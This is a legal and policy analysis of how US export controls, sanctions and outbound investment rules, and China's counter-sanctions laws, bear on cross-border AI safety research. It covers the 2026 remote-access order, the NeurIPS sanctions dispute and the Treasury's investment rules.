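BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website in June. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under the old position, a foreigner's use of software on an American server was not an export if the foreigner could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone who types a question into Fable fits that description well. China's commerce ministry made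 much the same distinction in its own export proposal in October.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. That inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill as pending on 4 December.

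The government's case is stronger for Chinese users than for everyone else. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That worry is a much weaker reason to require a licence for a Canadian nurse or an Anthropic engineer from India. If Commerce issued a narrower order covering only users in China, a court might be more willing to uphold it, but it would affect Chinese safety researchers just as badly.

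One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It filed its complaint in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 export control act and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether using a model remotely can be an export, so Commerce could claim again that it is.

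### The November rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that filled data centres in South-East Asia with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars and sold computing time to Chinese technology firms.

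BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The government now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", which affects searches for the rule. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Commerce Department must have resisted the rule to the end.

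The rule controls the chips and does not adopt the June theory that remote use is itself an export. Anyone who exports or reexports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to or for a company based in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or owned by a parent there. The same applies to the other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers above the threshold. BIS reviews applications case by case, a more favourable standard than the presumption of denial for exports to Zhipu.

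Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some may decide it is easier to drop their Chinese customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips involved. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), Nvidia's H200 has a TPP below 21,000, so it would take more than 570 of them to reach the threshold. Fewer of the newer chips would be needed.

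Most safety testing needs far less computing power than the limit allows. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters takes up about 2.5 terabytes, which fits in the memory of roughly 18 H200s. A team that ran several copies at once would still be well under the limit. Only a group training a large model of its own would be likely to reach it.

It is harder to tell whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the customer as "an entity", which might suggest a separate count for each one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and notes that the threshold also applies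 across data centres that are linked to work as one. That advice makes most sense if all the Chinese customers count together. If they do, a safety group renting 20 chips could need a licensed data centre because a large Chinese technology company rents 2,000 in the same building.

### Can a foreign donor still pay for computing power?

The London foundation from the earlier example could probably give a safety group in Beijing the use of some American chips for testing.

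| What the foundation does | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Ships a server with advanced chips to Beijing | Licence needed |
| Buys the server for the group's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence needed, because the parent is in China |
| Rents a few dozen chips for the group in a data centre abroad | No licence if the data centre's Chinese use stays under the threshold |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP for the group | The data centre needs a licence |
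| Pays for time at a Chinese cloud company that bought American chips under licence | Allowed for an unlisted group |

BIS confirmed the second row in guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The last row depends on conditions that BIS set in January for selling certain chips to China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the buyer to screen remote users and keep out prohibited parties, including organisations on the Entity List, so the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence could not use this route.

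The November rule covers the group even if payment comes from London. It applies to computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese entity, including through indirect access, so the data centre has to consider who uses the chips as well as who pays. BIS also requires data centres to check their customers' ownership. The foundation should tell the provider at the start who will use the chips, because an operator that learns later that the users are in Beijing may close the account mid-project.

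The rule is less clear about universities and non-profits. BIS refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others. A public university is an entity, so a cautious operator will treat it as covered. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but mentions no exemption for safety research in its summary. A safety organisation could request one in the comment period, which is open until 19 January 2027.

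Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company's data centre in Singapore may therefore have capacity when a local competitor's does not, though the rule on Chinese customers applies to both.

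China's data rules still apply to anything the Beijing group uploads to Singapore, and the Overseas NGO Management Law may apply even if the foundation pays a Singapore company directly.

### What happened to the control on model weights

The Biden administration had tried to control the models themselves in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but did not cover open weights.

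BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule, and the November 2026 rule did so, removing the entry for the weights (4E091) from the control list.

No entry now deals specifically with closed weights, but the general rules remain. An American who sent unpublished weights to Zhipu would probably still need a licence, and one who knew that the weights would go to military intelligence could also need one. In June, the United States claimed the power to stop foreigners from querying closed models, even though it now has no standing rule written specifically for transferring them.

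Very little of this affects Chinese safety researchers in practice, because American developers do not give closed weights to outsiders in China. It matters more for research on how models work internally, which requires the weights, but Chinese researchers can do that work on open models, including Chinese ones.

### The developers' own bans

American developers bar most Chinese users under their own terms, regardless of what export law requires. OpenAI told developers in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from countries it does not support, which include China. Anthropic does not offer its services in China either. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region.

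Anthropic gave two security reasons. Chinese law can oblige companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and a Chinese developer could use Claude's answers to train a rival model. The second concern is also commercial. Both apply much more to a Chinese AI company than to a university team that sends a few thousand test questions.

These bans depend on location and ownership rather than citizenship. A Chinese citizen at a British university can normally use Claude, but a British professor cannot while working in Beijing, and neither can a British safety start-up with a majority owner there. Terms change more often than regulations, so a research team should read the current terms before it designs a study around a particular model.

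A company can make exceptions to its own terms, but not to the law. A Chinese institute could ask an American developer for supervised access to run a safety test, and before June 2026 BIS's old opinions supported the view that this needed no licence. A developer that has just promised to coordinate its releases with the government would now probably ask Washington first.

### One test, before, during and after the order

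Suppose a Chinese computer scientist at a university in London and a former classmate at a university in Beijing both want to test whether Fable 5 would help someone break into a hospital's network.

Before 12 June the London researcher could open an account. On BIS's published view, her use of the model was not an export. She still needed Anthropic's permission to test the model seriously, because that involves trying to bypass its safeguards to get harmful output, which Anthropic's usage policy forbids without authorisation. Her classmate's position under export law was much the same, since sending questions to a server gave him no software or code, but Anthropic's regional terms barred him from using the model. If he went through a reseller, he would break those terms and could not be sure which model was answering.

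From 12 June both needed a US licence. She would have needed hers to use a commercial product in London, as would a British citizen at the next desk. A licence would not have helped, because Anthropic had switched the model off. She could have continued with an older Claude model or another company's, but the results would not have answered her question about Fable. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering defensive work. The exemption of 26 June did not help her, because it covered Mythos 5 and selected American organisations.

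Since 1 July the London researcher has been back in her original position, with two complications. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data, including her private test prompts, for 30 days. It has also promised to tell the government about malicious activity involving the model, and a researcher who asks for help attacking a hospital looks much like a criminal making the same request. She should get written authorisation before she starts, and give Anthropic the account name and the dates of the test.

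Her classmate in Beijing still cannot use Fable. He can send her his prompts, as long as they contain no undisclosed software flaws or data that Chinese law restricts. She can run them if Anthropic agrees, since its terms may also forbid using the model on behalf of someone in China. She should send back only scores and refusal rates, not any working attack that the model produced.

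## Publishing and conferences: the NeurIPS 2026 dispute and Chinese countermeasures

US export rules generally do not apply to the contents of published papers, so journals and conferences are among the easiest places for American and Chinese safety researchers to work together. US sanctions can still interfere, because they restrict services as well as goods, and reviewing or editing a paper may count as a service. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS misjudged the scope of the sanctions, and China's largest scientific association turned against them within days.

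### The dispute, 23 to 27 March 2026

A non-profit foundation in San Diego runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which tens of thousands of researchers normally attend each year, but much of the research comes from China. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

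On 23 March the foundation released its handbook for authors. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on an independent blog, reproduces the original passage. The foundation wrote that US law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it was "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". The passage linked to the search tool of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions. The tool covers several lists, and the foundation did not specify which one it meant. Until then NeurIPS had refused papers only from bodies on the SDN list, according to the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista. The new text seemed to exclude companies such as Huawei and SenseTime too.

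The China Computer Federation replied on Wednesday by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers or serve as reviewers or area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing. It also threatened to blacklist the conference, as Chow reported in *The China Computer Federation calls for a boycott of AI conference NeurIPS*. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

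On Thursday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, as Tang reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Some of the protest came from outside China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for the conference although none of the lists affected her. NeurIPS posted a vague reply that day but did not apologise.

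On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stopped counting that year's NeurIPS papers as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for its projects (CAST, *Statement*, 2026). CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly, an exception to the second measure that most reports missed.

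Later that day NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said the linked tool covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. The new wording in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars only SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It accepts bodies that the government classes as "Non-SDN". It also mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury.

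The boycott's effect is hard to judge. NeurIPS said the change corrected a mistake, and researchers outside China had also objected. But the foundation went from a vague reply to a full apology in about a day, and China's largest scientific association withdrew its support in between, so the pressure probably at least sped up the foundation's response.

In April The Wire China reported that CAST had kept its position despite the apology and that some Chinese researchers were still deciding whether to submit by the May deadline. One former area chair said that many colleagues would stay away because a NeurIPS paper might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies were also talking to the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about how to compete. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December with a Peking University researcher among its organisers. The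 break is therefore not complete, though one organiser's involvement does not show how many Chinese authors stayed away.

### What each list forbids

The foundation's mistake was to treat several American lists as if they had the same effect.

| List | Who keeps it | What it restricts | Effect on a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Almost all dealings with Americans, including services | Publisher probably has to refuse it |
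| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list | Treasury | American trading in the companies' publicly listed securities | None |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exports of items subject to the EAR | None for material meant for publication |

Huawei is on the second and third lists, neither of which stops an American conference from reviewing its papers. The confusion extended beyond NeurIPS to an AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article, which placed Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list. Other accounts contradict this.

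Reports also disagree about whether the linked tool covered the Entity List. *Wired*'s *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that it did, but The Transmitter described the tool as the Treasury's, and the Commerce Department maintains the Entity List. If *Wired* was right, the March handbook would have excluded Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for four days. Neither organization appears to be on the SDN list, so their staff can submit safety papers under the present wording.

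The legal position is much harder for a body on the SDN list, because the sanctions have no general exclusion for fundamental research like the one in the export rules. US sanctions law does exempt "informational materials", but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* points out that the exemption covers finished works and may not cover services that help to create them. Peer review falls between the two, because a reviewer reads a nearly finished work and then tells the author how to improve it.

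No court has ruled on the question, and two earlier OFAC decisions give only partial guidance. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. This let IEEE, an American engineering society, keep reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to Caixin's summary, OFAC still thought that substantially rewriting a paper, or co-writing it with a sanctioned party, could be a prohibited service. An American scientist who helps an SDN's laboratory draft a safety paper is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who reviews it.

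The other decision was a 2024 settlement in the lawsuit GPE v. OFAC. OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service under certain conditions, including that no money changed hands and the organisers gave no technical assistance. OFAC described this as a narrow finding on particular facts. The settlement offers some reassurance to the organiser of an AI safety forum, but it may not cover a closed workshop where participants help each other with unpublished work.

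Some researchers suggested moving NeurIPS out of the United States. Holding the conference abroad would make no difference, because the American foundation that runs it must obey US sanctions wherever it operates. Moving the foundation itself would help more, but its American reviewers and editors would still have to comply.

NeurIPS's new wording does not define "affiliated", so it is unclear whether the foundation would refuse a university scientist who also advises an SDN, or a paper with one SDN employee among its ten authors. Tang counted about 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list but did not explain the figure. A research team with an industrial partner should search the list for the partner's full Chinese and English names before submitting.

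### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The Chinese computer federation had reacted in much the same way in 2019, when IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. IEEE later reversed the ban. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) attributes the reversal to strong opposition from Chinese academics. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives more weight to the Commerce Department's clarification that its export rules did not restrict peer review.

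The two explanations are compatible, since the protest gave IEEE a reason to ask the department, and the department's answer allowed IEEE to back down. The answer is also consistent with the EAR's exclusion for manuscripts that authors send to reviewers before publication.

IEEE ended up with more legal certainty than NeurIPS has now, because the government told IEEE what the export rules meant. NeurIPS interpreted the scope of the sanctions itself, and OFAC has not said publicly whether it agrees. If OFAC read the sanctions more strictly, the foundation would have to change its policy again.

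IEEE also writes technical standards, and the EAR's allowance for standards work would help if Zhipu engineers sat on a committee drafting a common method for testing whether a model assists with cyberattacks. Using the same meeting to help Zhipu fix its own model would be risky, and the allowance probably does not cover a conference workshop whose participants only hope that a standard will follow. The allowance is part of the export rules, so it gives no protection from sanctions if a committee member is an SDN.

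### China's laws against foreign sanctions

CAST and the computer federation are not government departments, and their boycott relied on money and academic credit. China also has laws against foreign sanctions, which it built up from 2020 and now uses regularly.

| Instrument | What it allows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (September 2020) | The commerce ministry can restrict trade and investment by foreign bodies that cut off or discriminate against Chinese ones | First listings in February 2023; 67 in 2025 |
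| Blocking rules (January 2021) | The ministry can forbid people in China to comply with a particular foreign measure | First order on 2 May 2026 |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | Visa bans and asset freezes; Chinese parties can sue those who carry out foreign sanctions | A 2024 case in Nanjing settled for 99.7 million yuan |
| Regulations implementing that law (March 2025) | Adds bans on data transfers, exit bans and seizure of intellectual property | Part of the basis for the May 2026 order |
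| Decree 834 (April 2026) | Limits information-gathering about Chinese supply chains | No published case found |
| Decree 835 (April 2026) | Blocks foreign measures that China considers improper outside their own territory | First used on 15 May 2026, against an EU investigation |

Most of these dates and figures come from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

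Decree 835, published seventeen days after the NeurIPS apology, is the broadest of the Chinese countermeasures. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) translates it in full. The justice ministry first decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a proper connection with the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. The ministry may then announce its finding, after which no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so. The government can put foreigners who "promote or participate in" such a measure on a malicious entity list. Geopolitechs translates this as a list of "unreliable entities", but it is separate from the 2020 list of that name.

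A listed body can face visa refusals, asset freezes, fines and a ban on receiving data from China. The same penalties can extend to organisations it controls or helped to set up or run, which could include a joint laboratory. Criminal liability is also possible, but Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) notes that the decree creates no new offences and relies on existing criminal law.

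The word "promote" should concern policy organisations more than laboratories. Morgan Lewis thinks it could cover lobbying, public advocacy or urging others to cut ties with Chinese bodies. Many Western AI safety groups also argue for tighter export controls on China. A think tank that campaigns for a Chinese laboratory to be listed while running a dialogue with that laboratory's scientists now has legal as well as diplomatic reasons to worry.

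Decree 834 could affect interviews. A foreigner who asks a Chinese developer where it gets its chips is collecting supply chain information, which the government can now treat as a problem under the decree, separately from the Counterespionage Law.

### Can obeying American law break Chinese law?

Complying with US sanctions can break Chinese law. On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries, which the United States had put on the SDN list for allegedly dealing in Iranian oil. This was the ministry's first order under the 2021 blocking rules. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese citizens, foreign nationals in China and Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies. An American who works for a bank in Shanghai therefore breaks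 US law by processing a payment for one of the refineries and risks breaking Chinese law by refusing it. The bank can ask the ministry for an exemption.

The second case concerned an EU subsidy investigation, not sanctions. On 15 May the justice ministry used Decree 835 to prohibit help with the investigation into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, after the European Commission demanded extensive records held in China. The ministry could respond in the same way if a foreign AI regulator demanded a Chinese developer's internal safety records. Lawyers differ on whether the prohibition applies outside China. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes it as applying within China, while Debevoise thinks it arguably reaches people elsewhere, though with unclear practical effect.

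Neither order concerns AI, and there appears to be no Chinese order against compliance with the Entity List. The blocking rules also focus on foreign measures that stop Chinese firms from trading with third countries, which fits the Iranian oil sanctions better than a US refusal to export American software. So an American who declines to send Zhipu a controlled program is not defying any published Chinese order.

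The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law complicates the answer because it lets a Chinese party sue without waiting for a government order. A Chinese court would decide whether an Entity List restriction counts as a "discriminatory restrictive measure" under that law, and Chinese officials have long described US listings in similar terms. The outcome would depend heavily on how far the American side goes beyond what US law requires.

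| What an American non-profit does | Does US law require it? | Exposure in China |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to give Zhipu a controlled private tool without a licence | Yes | Low; a lawsuit is conceivable |
| Ends all work with Zhipu | No | Higher, because it cut off a partner without having to |
| Refuses a paper from an SDN | Probably | Serious for staff in China if a blocking order names the SDN |
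| Urges other groups to avoid Zhipu | No | Possible listing for "promoting" a foreign measure, if China has identified one |

Overcompliance is therefore the riskier course in China. Morgan Lewis warns that even an internal policy of following foreign sanctions everywhere could count as implementing them. Berkeley Lab's general practice of declining work with listed bodies is close to such a policy, although China does not seem to have objected.

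### The listing of TechInsights

The Chinese measure closest to AI research so far targets TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they were made. On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry put the firm and its branches on the unreliable entity list. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported that since 2023 the firm had revealed much about Huawei's AI chips, including their reliance on foreign parts. The listing came less than a week after the firm's latest findings, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025).

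The ministry gave no separate reason for listing TechInsights. It accused the listed bodies as a group of cooperating militarily with Taiwan, making hostile statements about China, or helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The last charge fits TechInsights best, because American officials can use its findings to enforce chip controls.

Under the listing, TechInsights may not trade with China or make new investments there. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that nobody in China may do business or cooperate with the listed bodies, including by sending them data or sensitive information. Steptoe says this data ban is new. If the ministry listed a foreign AI testing group on the same terms, the group's Beijing partner could not lawfully send it a table of refusal rates, even if China's other rules allowed the transfer.

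A group that studies how many chips a Chinese developer has, or whether it trained a model on smuggled chips, is much closer to this case than a group that only tests whether Chinese models refuse dangerous requests. The same announcement also listed an international security forum, so the ministry does not limit the list to companies that sell weapons or technology.

Trade negotiations can soften these measures. China's commerce ministry put 11 American entities on its unreliable entity list in April 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it extended its suspension of the restrictions on them by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a matching extension for 16 others, which China had barred from receiving dual-use goods. Both extensions run from 10 November. Chinese companies still have to apply for approval to deal with the 11.

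Neither announcement mentions TechInsights. The trackers Digital Policy Alert and Global Trade Alert (2025) show the October 2025 listings as in force, with no end date. In June 2026, China responded to new American listings of Chinese firms by placing ten American entities on its export control list and barring government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, according to *China urges US to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026).

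### Dropping a Chinese partner

Suppose an American non-profit agrees to build a safety benchmark with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Halfway through, its board learns that the Academy is on the Entity List and cancels the whole project, including the parts that US law allows.

In theory, the non-profit now faces several risks. The Academy could sue it in a Chinese court for losses and ask the judge to order it to stop applying the American restrictions. The commerce ministry could put it on the unreliable entity list for suspending normal dealings. If the justice ministry first found that the Entity List was improper, Decree 835 would allow further penalties. The decree's exemption for those forced to comply with a foreign measure mentions only Chinese citizens and organisations, so the non-profit may be unable to apply. Staff who later visited Beijing could face an exit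 ban.

There seems to be no published case of China punishing a foreign non-profit for ending a research partnership because of US law. The known lawsuits are commercial and involve much larger sums. Haiyue Energy is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that the banks froze or handed over under US sanctions, and both cases were pending in July 2026. The chipmaker Wingtech wants about $1.2 billion from its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia and its executives over restrictions by the Dutch government. Unlike the banks, a small California charity usually has no branches or money in China that a court can reach, so the Academy would gain little from suing it.

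The law firm Debevoise thought in June that China had used its retaliatory powers sparingly, while another firm, Morgan Lewis, stressed the jump from three unreliable entity listings in 2024 to 67 in 2025. Most of the entities listed in October 2025 worked in defence or intelligence, so the increase is stronger evidence of risk to a drone maker than to an AI safety group.

A non-profit is more likely to face the kind of response NeurIPS did. Scientific bodies withdrew money and credit, and individual researchers decided that taking part was not worth the risk, but China did not publicly list the conference or sue it. An AI safety organisation that offended CAST could also lose an obvious sponsor for an office in China.

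The board could avoid most of this by stopping only what US law restricts. It could withhold its private code, continue the parts that both sides will publish, and let the agreement run to its end date. Morrison Foerster advises companies to specify in the contract each side's termination rights and where disputes will be resolved. A research agreement could also let either side withhold an item if its own law requires a licence, without ending the project. This clause should apply equally to Chinese and American law, since the Academy may need it too.

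## American money: investments, grants and federally funded research

China's scientific associations put pressure on NeurIPS by withholding travel money and academic credit. The United States also uses money to limit collaboration, and its rules depend on the kind of money. An American who buys shares in a Chinese AI company has to follow Treasury rules. A foundation that makes a grant mostly has to follow tax rules, and a professor with federal funding has to follow the funding agency's rules.

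### Who and what the Treasury rules cover

Since 2 January 2025, the Outbound Investment Security Program, under Part 850 of the US Treasury Department's regulations, has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI, and has required investors to report others. The Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) justified this partly on the grounds that American investors often bring prestige, management help and introductions to other investors and skilled staff, which could benefit a company whose technology the Chinese military can use.

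The rules bind US persons wherever they are. The term means almost the same as in the export rules on supporting weapons work and includes anyone in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston who invests in a friend's Beijing start-up is therefore a US person. A London foundation is not a US person, and the law firm Foley Hoag notes that a foreign parent does not become one by having an American subsidiary or staff. An American company must also report or prevent deals by the foreign entities it controls.

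The rules cover purchases of shares and of rights that can turn into shares. They also cover joint ventures, some stakes in foreign investment funds, and buying or setting up operations in China that will do restricted work. Loans count only if they give the lender something like ownership, such as a share of profits or a seat on the board.

Investors can generally buy publicly traded shares, as long as they get no unusual rights over the company. These rules therefore allow an American to buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but not to take part in a private funding round for the company.

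### When an AI investment is reportable or banned

The Treasury's restrictions depend on what the company develops, so a stake in a large developer is restricted even if the developer promises to spend all the money on safety. Meeting either of the two tests below is enough for the restriction to apply.

| Test | Investor must report the deal | Deal is banned |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | More than 10^23 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
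| Use of the AI system | Designed for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use among others; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Designed only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it |

A reportable deal is also banned if the company is on the Entity List or certain other American lists. The leading Chinese developers are almost certainly above the computing limit for a ban, which is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft export rules.

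Safety companies are not automatically exempt. A start-up that builds an AI agent to check whether other models can hack into networks is developing something close to a penetration testing tool, which attacks a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. An investment in the start-up may therefore be reportable, however little computing power the agent uses. A company that only writes test questions and marks the answers by hand is probably outside the rules, because it develops no AI system.

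The Treasury does not review each deal in advance, so investors decide for themselves whether the rules apply. They are responsible for what they knew and for what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". An investor in a safety start-up therefore needs to ask which models it has trained, how much computing power it used and who its customers are, and to put the answers in the contract. Investors must file any required report within 30 days of completing the deal, or within 30 days of discovering later that the deal was reportable.

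Even a small investment can be reportable under the Outbound Investment Security Program. In the program's first penalty, the Treasury fined the American company Amidi $200,000 for not reporting that a Chinese fund it controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). The penalty dates from July 2026, but the Treasury announced it only in October (Simpson Thacher, *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, 2026).

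The Treasury received only about 100 notifications from investors across the chip and AI industries in the program's first 21 months, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That could mean that Americans have largely stopped investing in these companies, or that some are not reporting their investments. The department says it has been monitoring unreported deals.

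### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

The program originally rested on a 2023 presidential order, which a later president could have withdrawn. Congress put the program into law on 18 December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The law firm Covington (2025) read the act as letting the Treasury resolve any conflicts between the statute and the existing rules, and noted that the department had 450 days to issue new rules.

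The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and will take comments until 7 December. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for the final rule. Until then Part 850 stays in force, and the new rules will not apply to earlier deals.

For AI, the proposal would replace both columns of the table with a single ban. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) says Americans could no longer invest in a covered Chinese company that develops any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the computing limits because the technology moves too fast for one number to identify advanced models. The proposed definition covers anything that runs on a model, including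 agent software, so the ban would almost certainly apply to the start-up that tests for hacking.

Biotechnology would be a new banned sector. Rhodium's summary of the list includes DNA sequencing technology and bioinformatics tools, mostly with no minimum level of sophistication. A Chinese company that screens synthetic DNA orders to prevent someone from making a pathogen could well fall under the ban. Neither WilmerHale nor Rhodium describes an exception for safety or biosecurity work.

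Two other changes would affect people who invest from outside the United States. An American partner at a London fund already may not direct banned deals, and would also have to report any notifiable deal that he or she knowingly directs. The rules would also cover companies that a Chinese person controls by contract or other means, even if that person owns less than half the shares.

The proposal is looser in one respect, since it would apply only to investments above $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). This would exempt an angel investor who puts $20,000 into a friend's company, but it would not exempt Amidi.

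China's commerce ministry objected within days to the US proposal to expand curbs on outbound investment. A spokesperson called the proposal discriminatory, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and reserved the right to respond (闫, 2026, *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs*).

The security argument has support in Washington beyond the Treasury. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". Zhipu's recent fundraising of about $5 billion suggests that the best-known Chinese developers can raise money without new American investors. The Treasury's point about contacts and management help is therefore probably stronger than its point about capital. The security argument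 is weakest for a small safety company, whose products mostly measure other people's models. But the Treasury would struggle to write an exception for such companies, because a developer could move its most useful work into a subsidiary and call it a safety company.

### Is a grant an investment?

A grant is not an investment under Part 850 if the donor gets nothing resembling ownership in return, because none of the covered deals is a gift. The US Treasury Department's 2023 notice, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, also listed university-to-university research, contracts and intellectual property licences among the activities the department did not intend to cover, unless they contained an element of a covered deal or were a way to evade the rules. The notice came before the final rule and is not binding, but the final list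 of covered deals is consistent with it.

The terms of an agreement matter more than its name. Some funders give start-ups a "convertible grant", which turns into shares if the company succeeds. This is a contingent equity interest, which the Treasury treats like shares. Converting it later counts as a separate deal, so the funder may be unable to convert if the company has meanwhile begun work that makes investment in it illegal.

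Foundations also make program-related investments, the US tax term for loans or share purchases with a charitable purpose. Part 850 has no exception for charitable purposes, so it treats a foundation that buys shares in a Beijing safety company to help the company survive like any other investor. An ordinary loan to the same company would probably be outside the rules.

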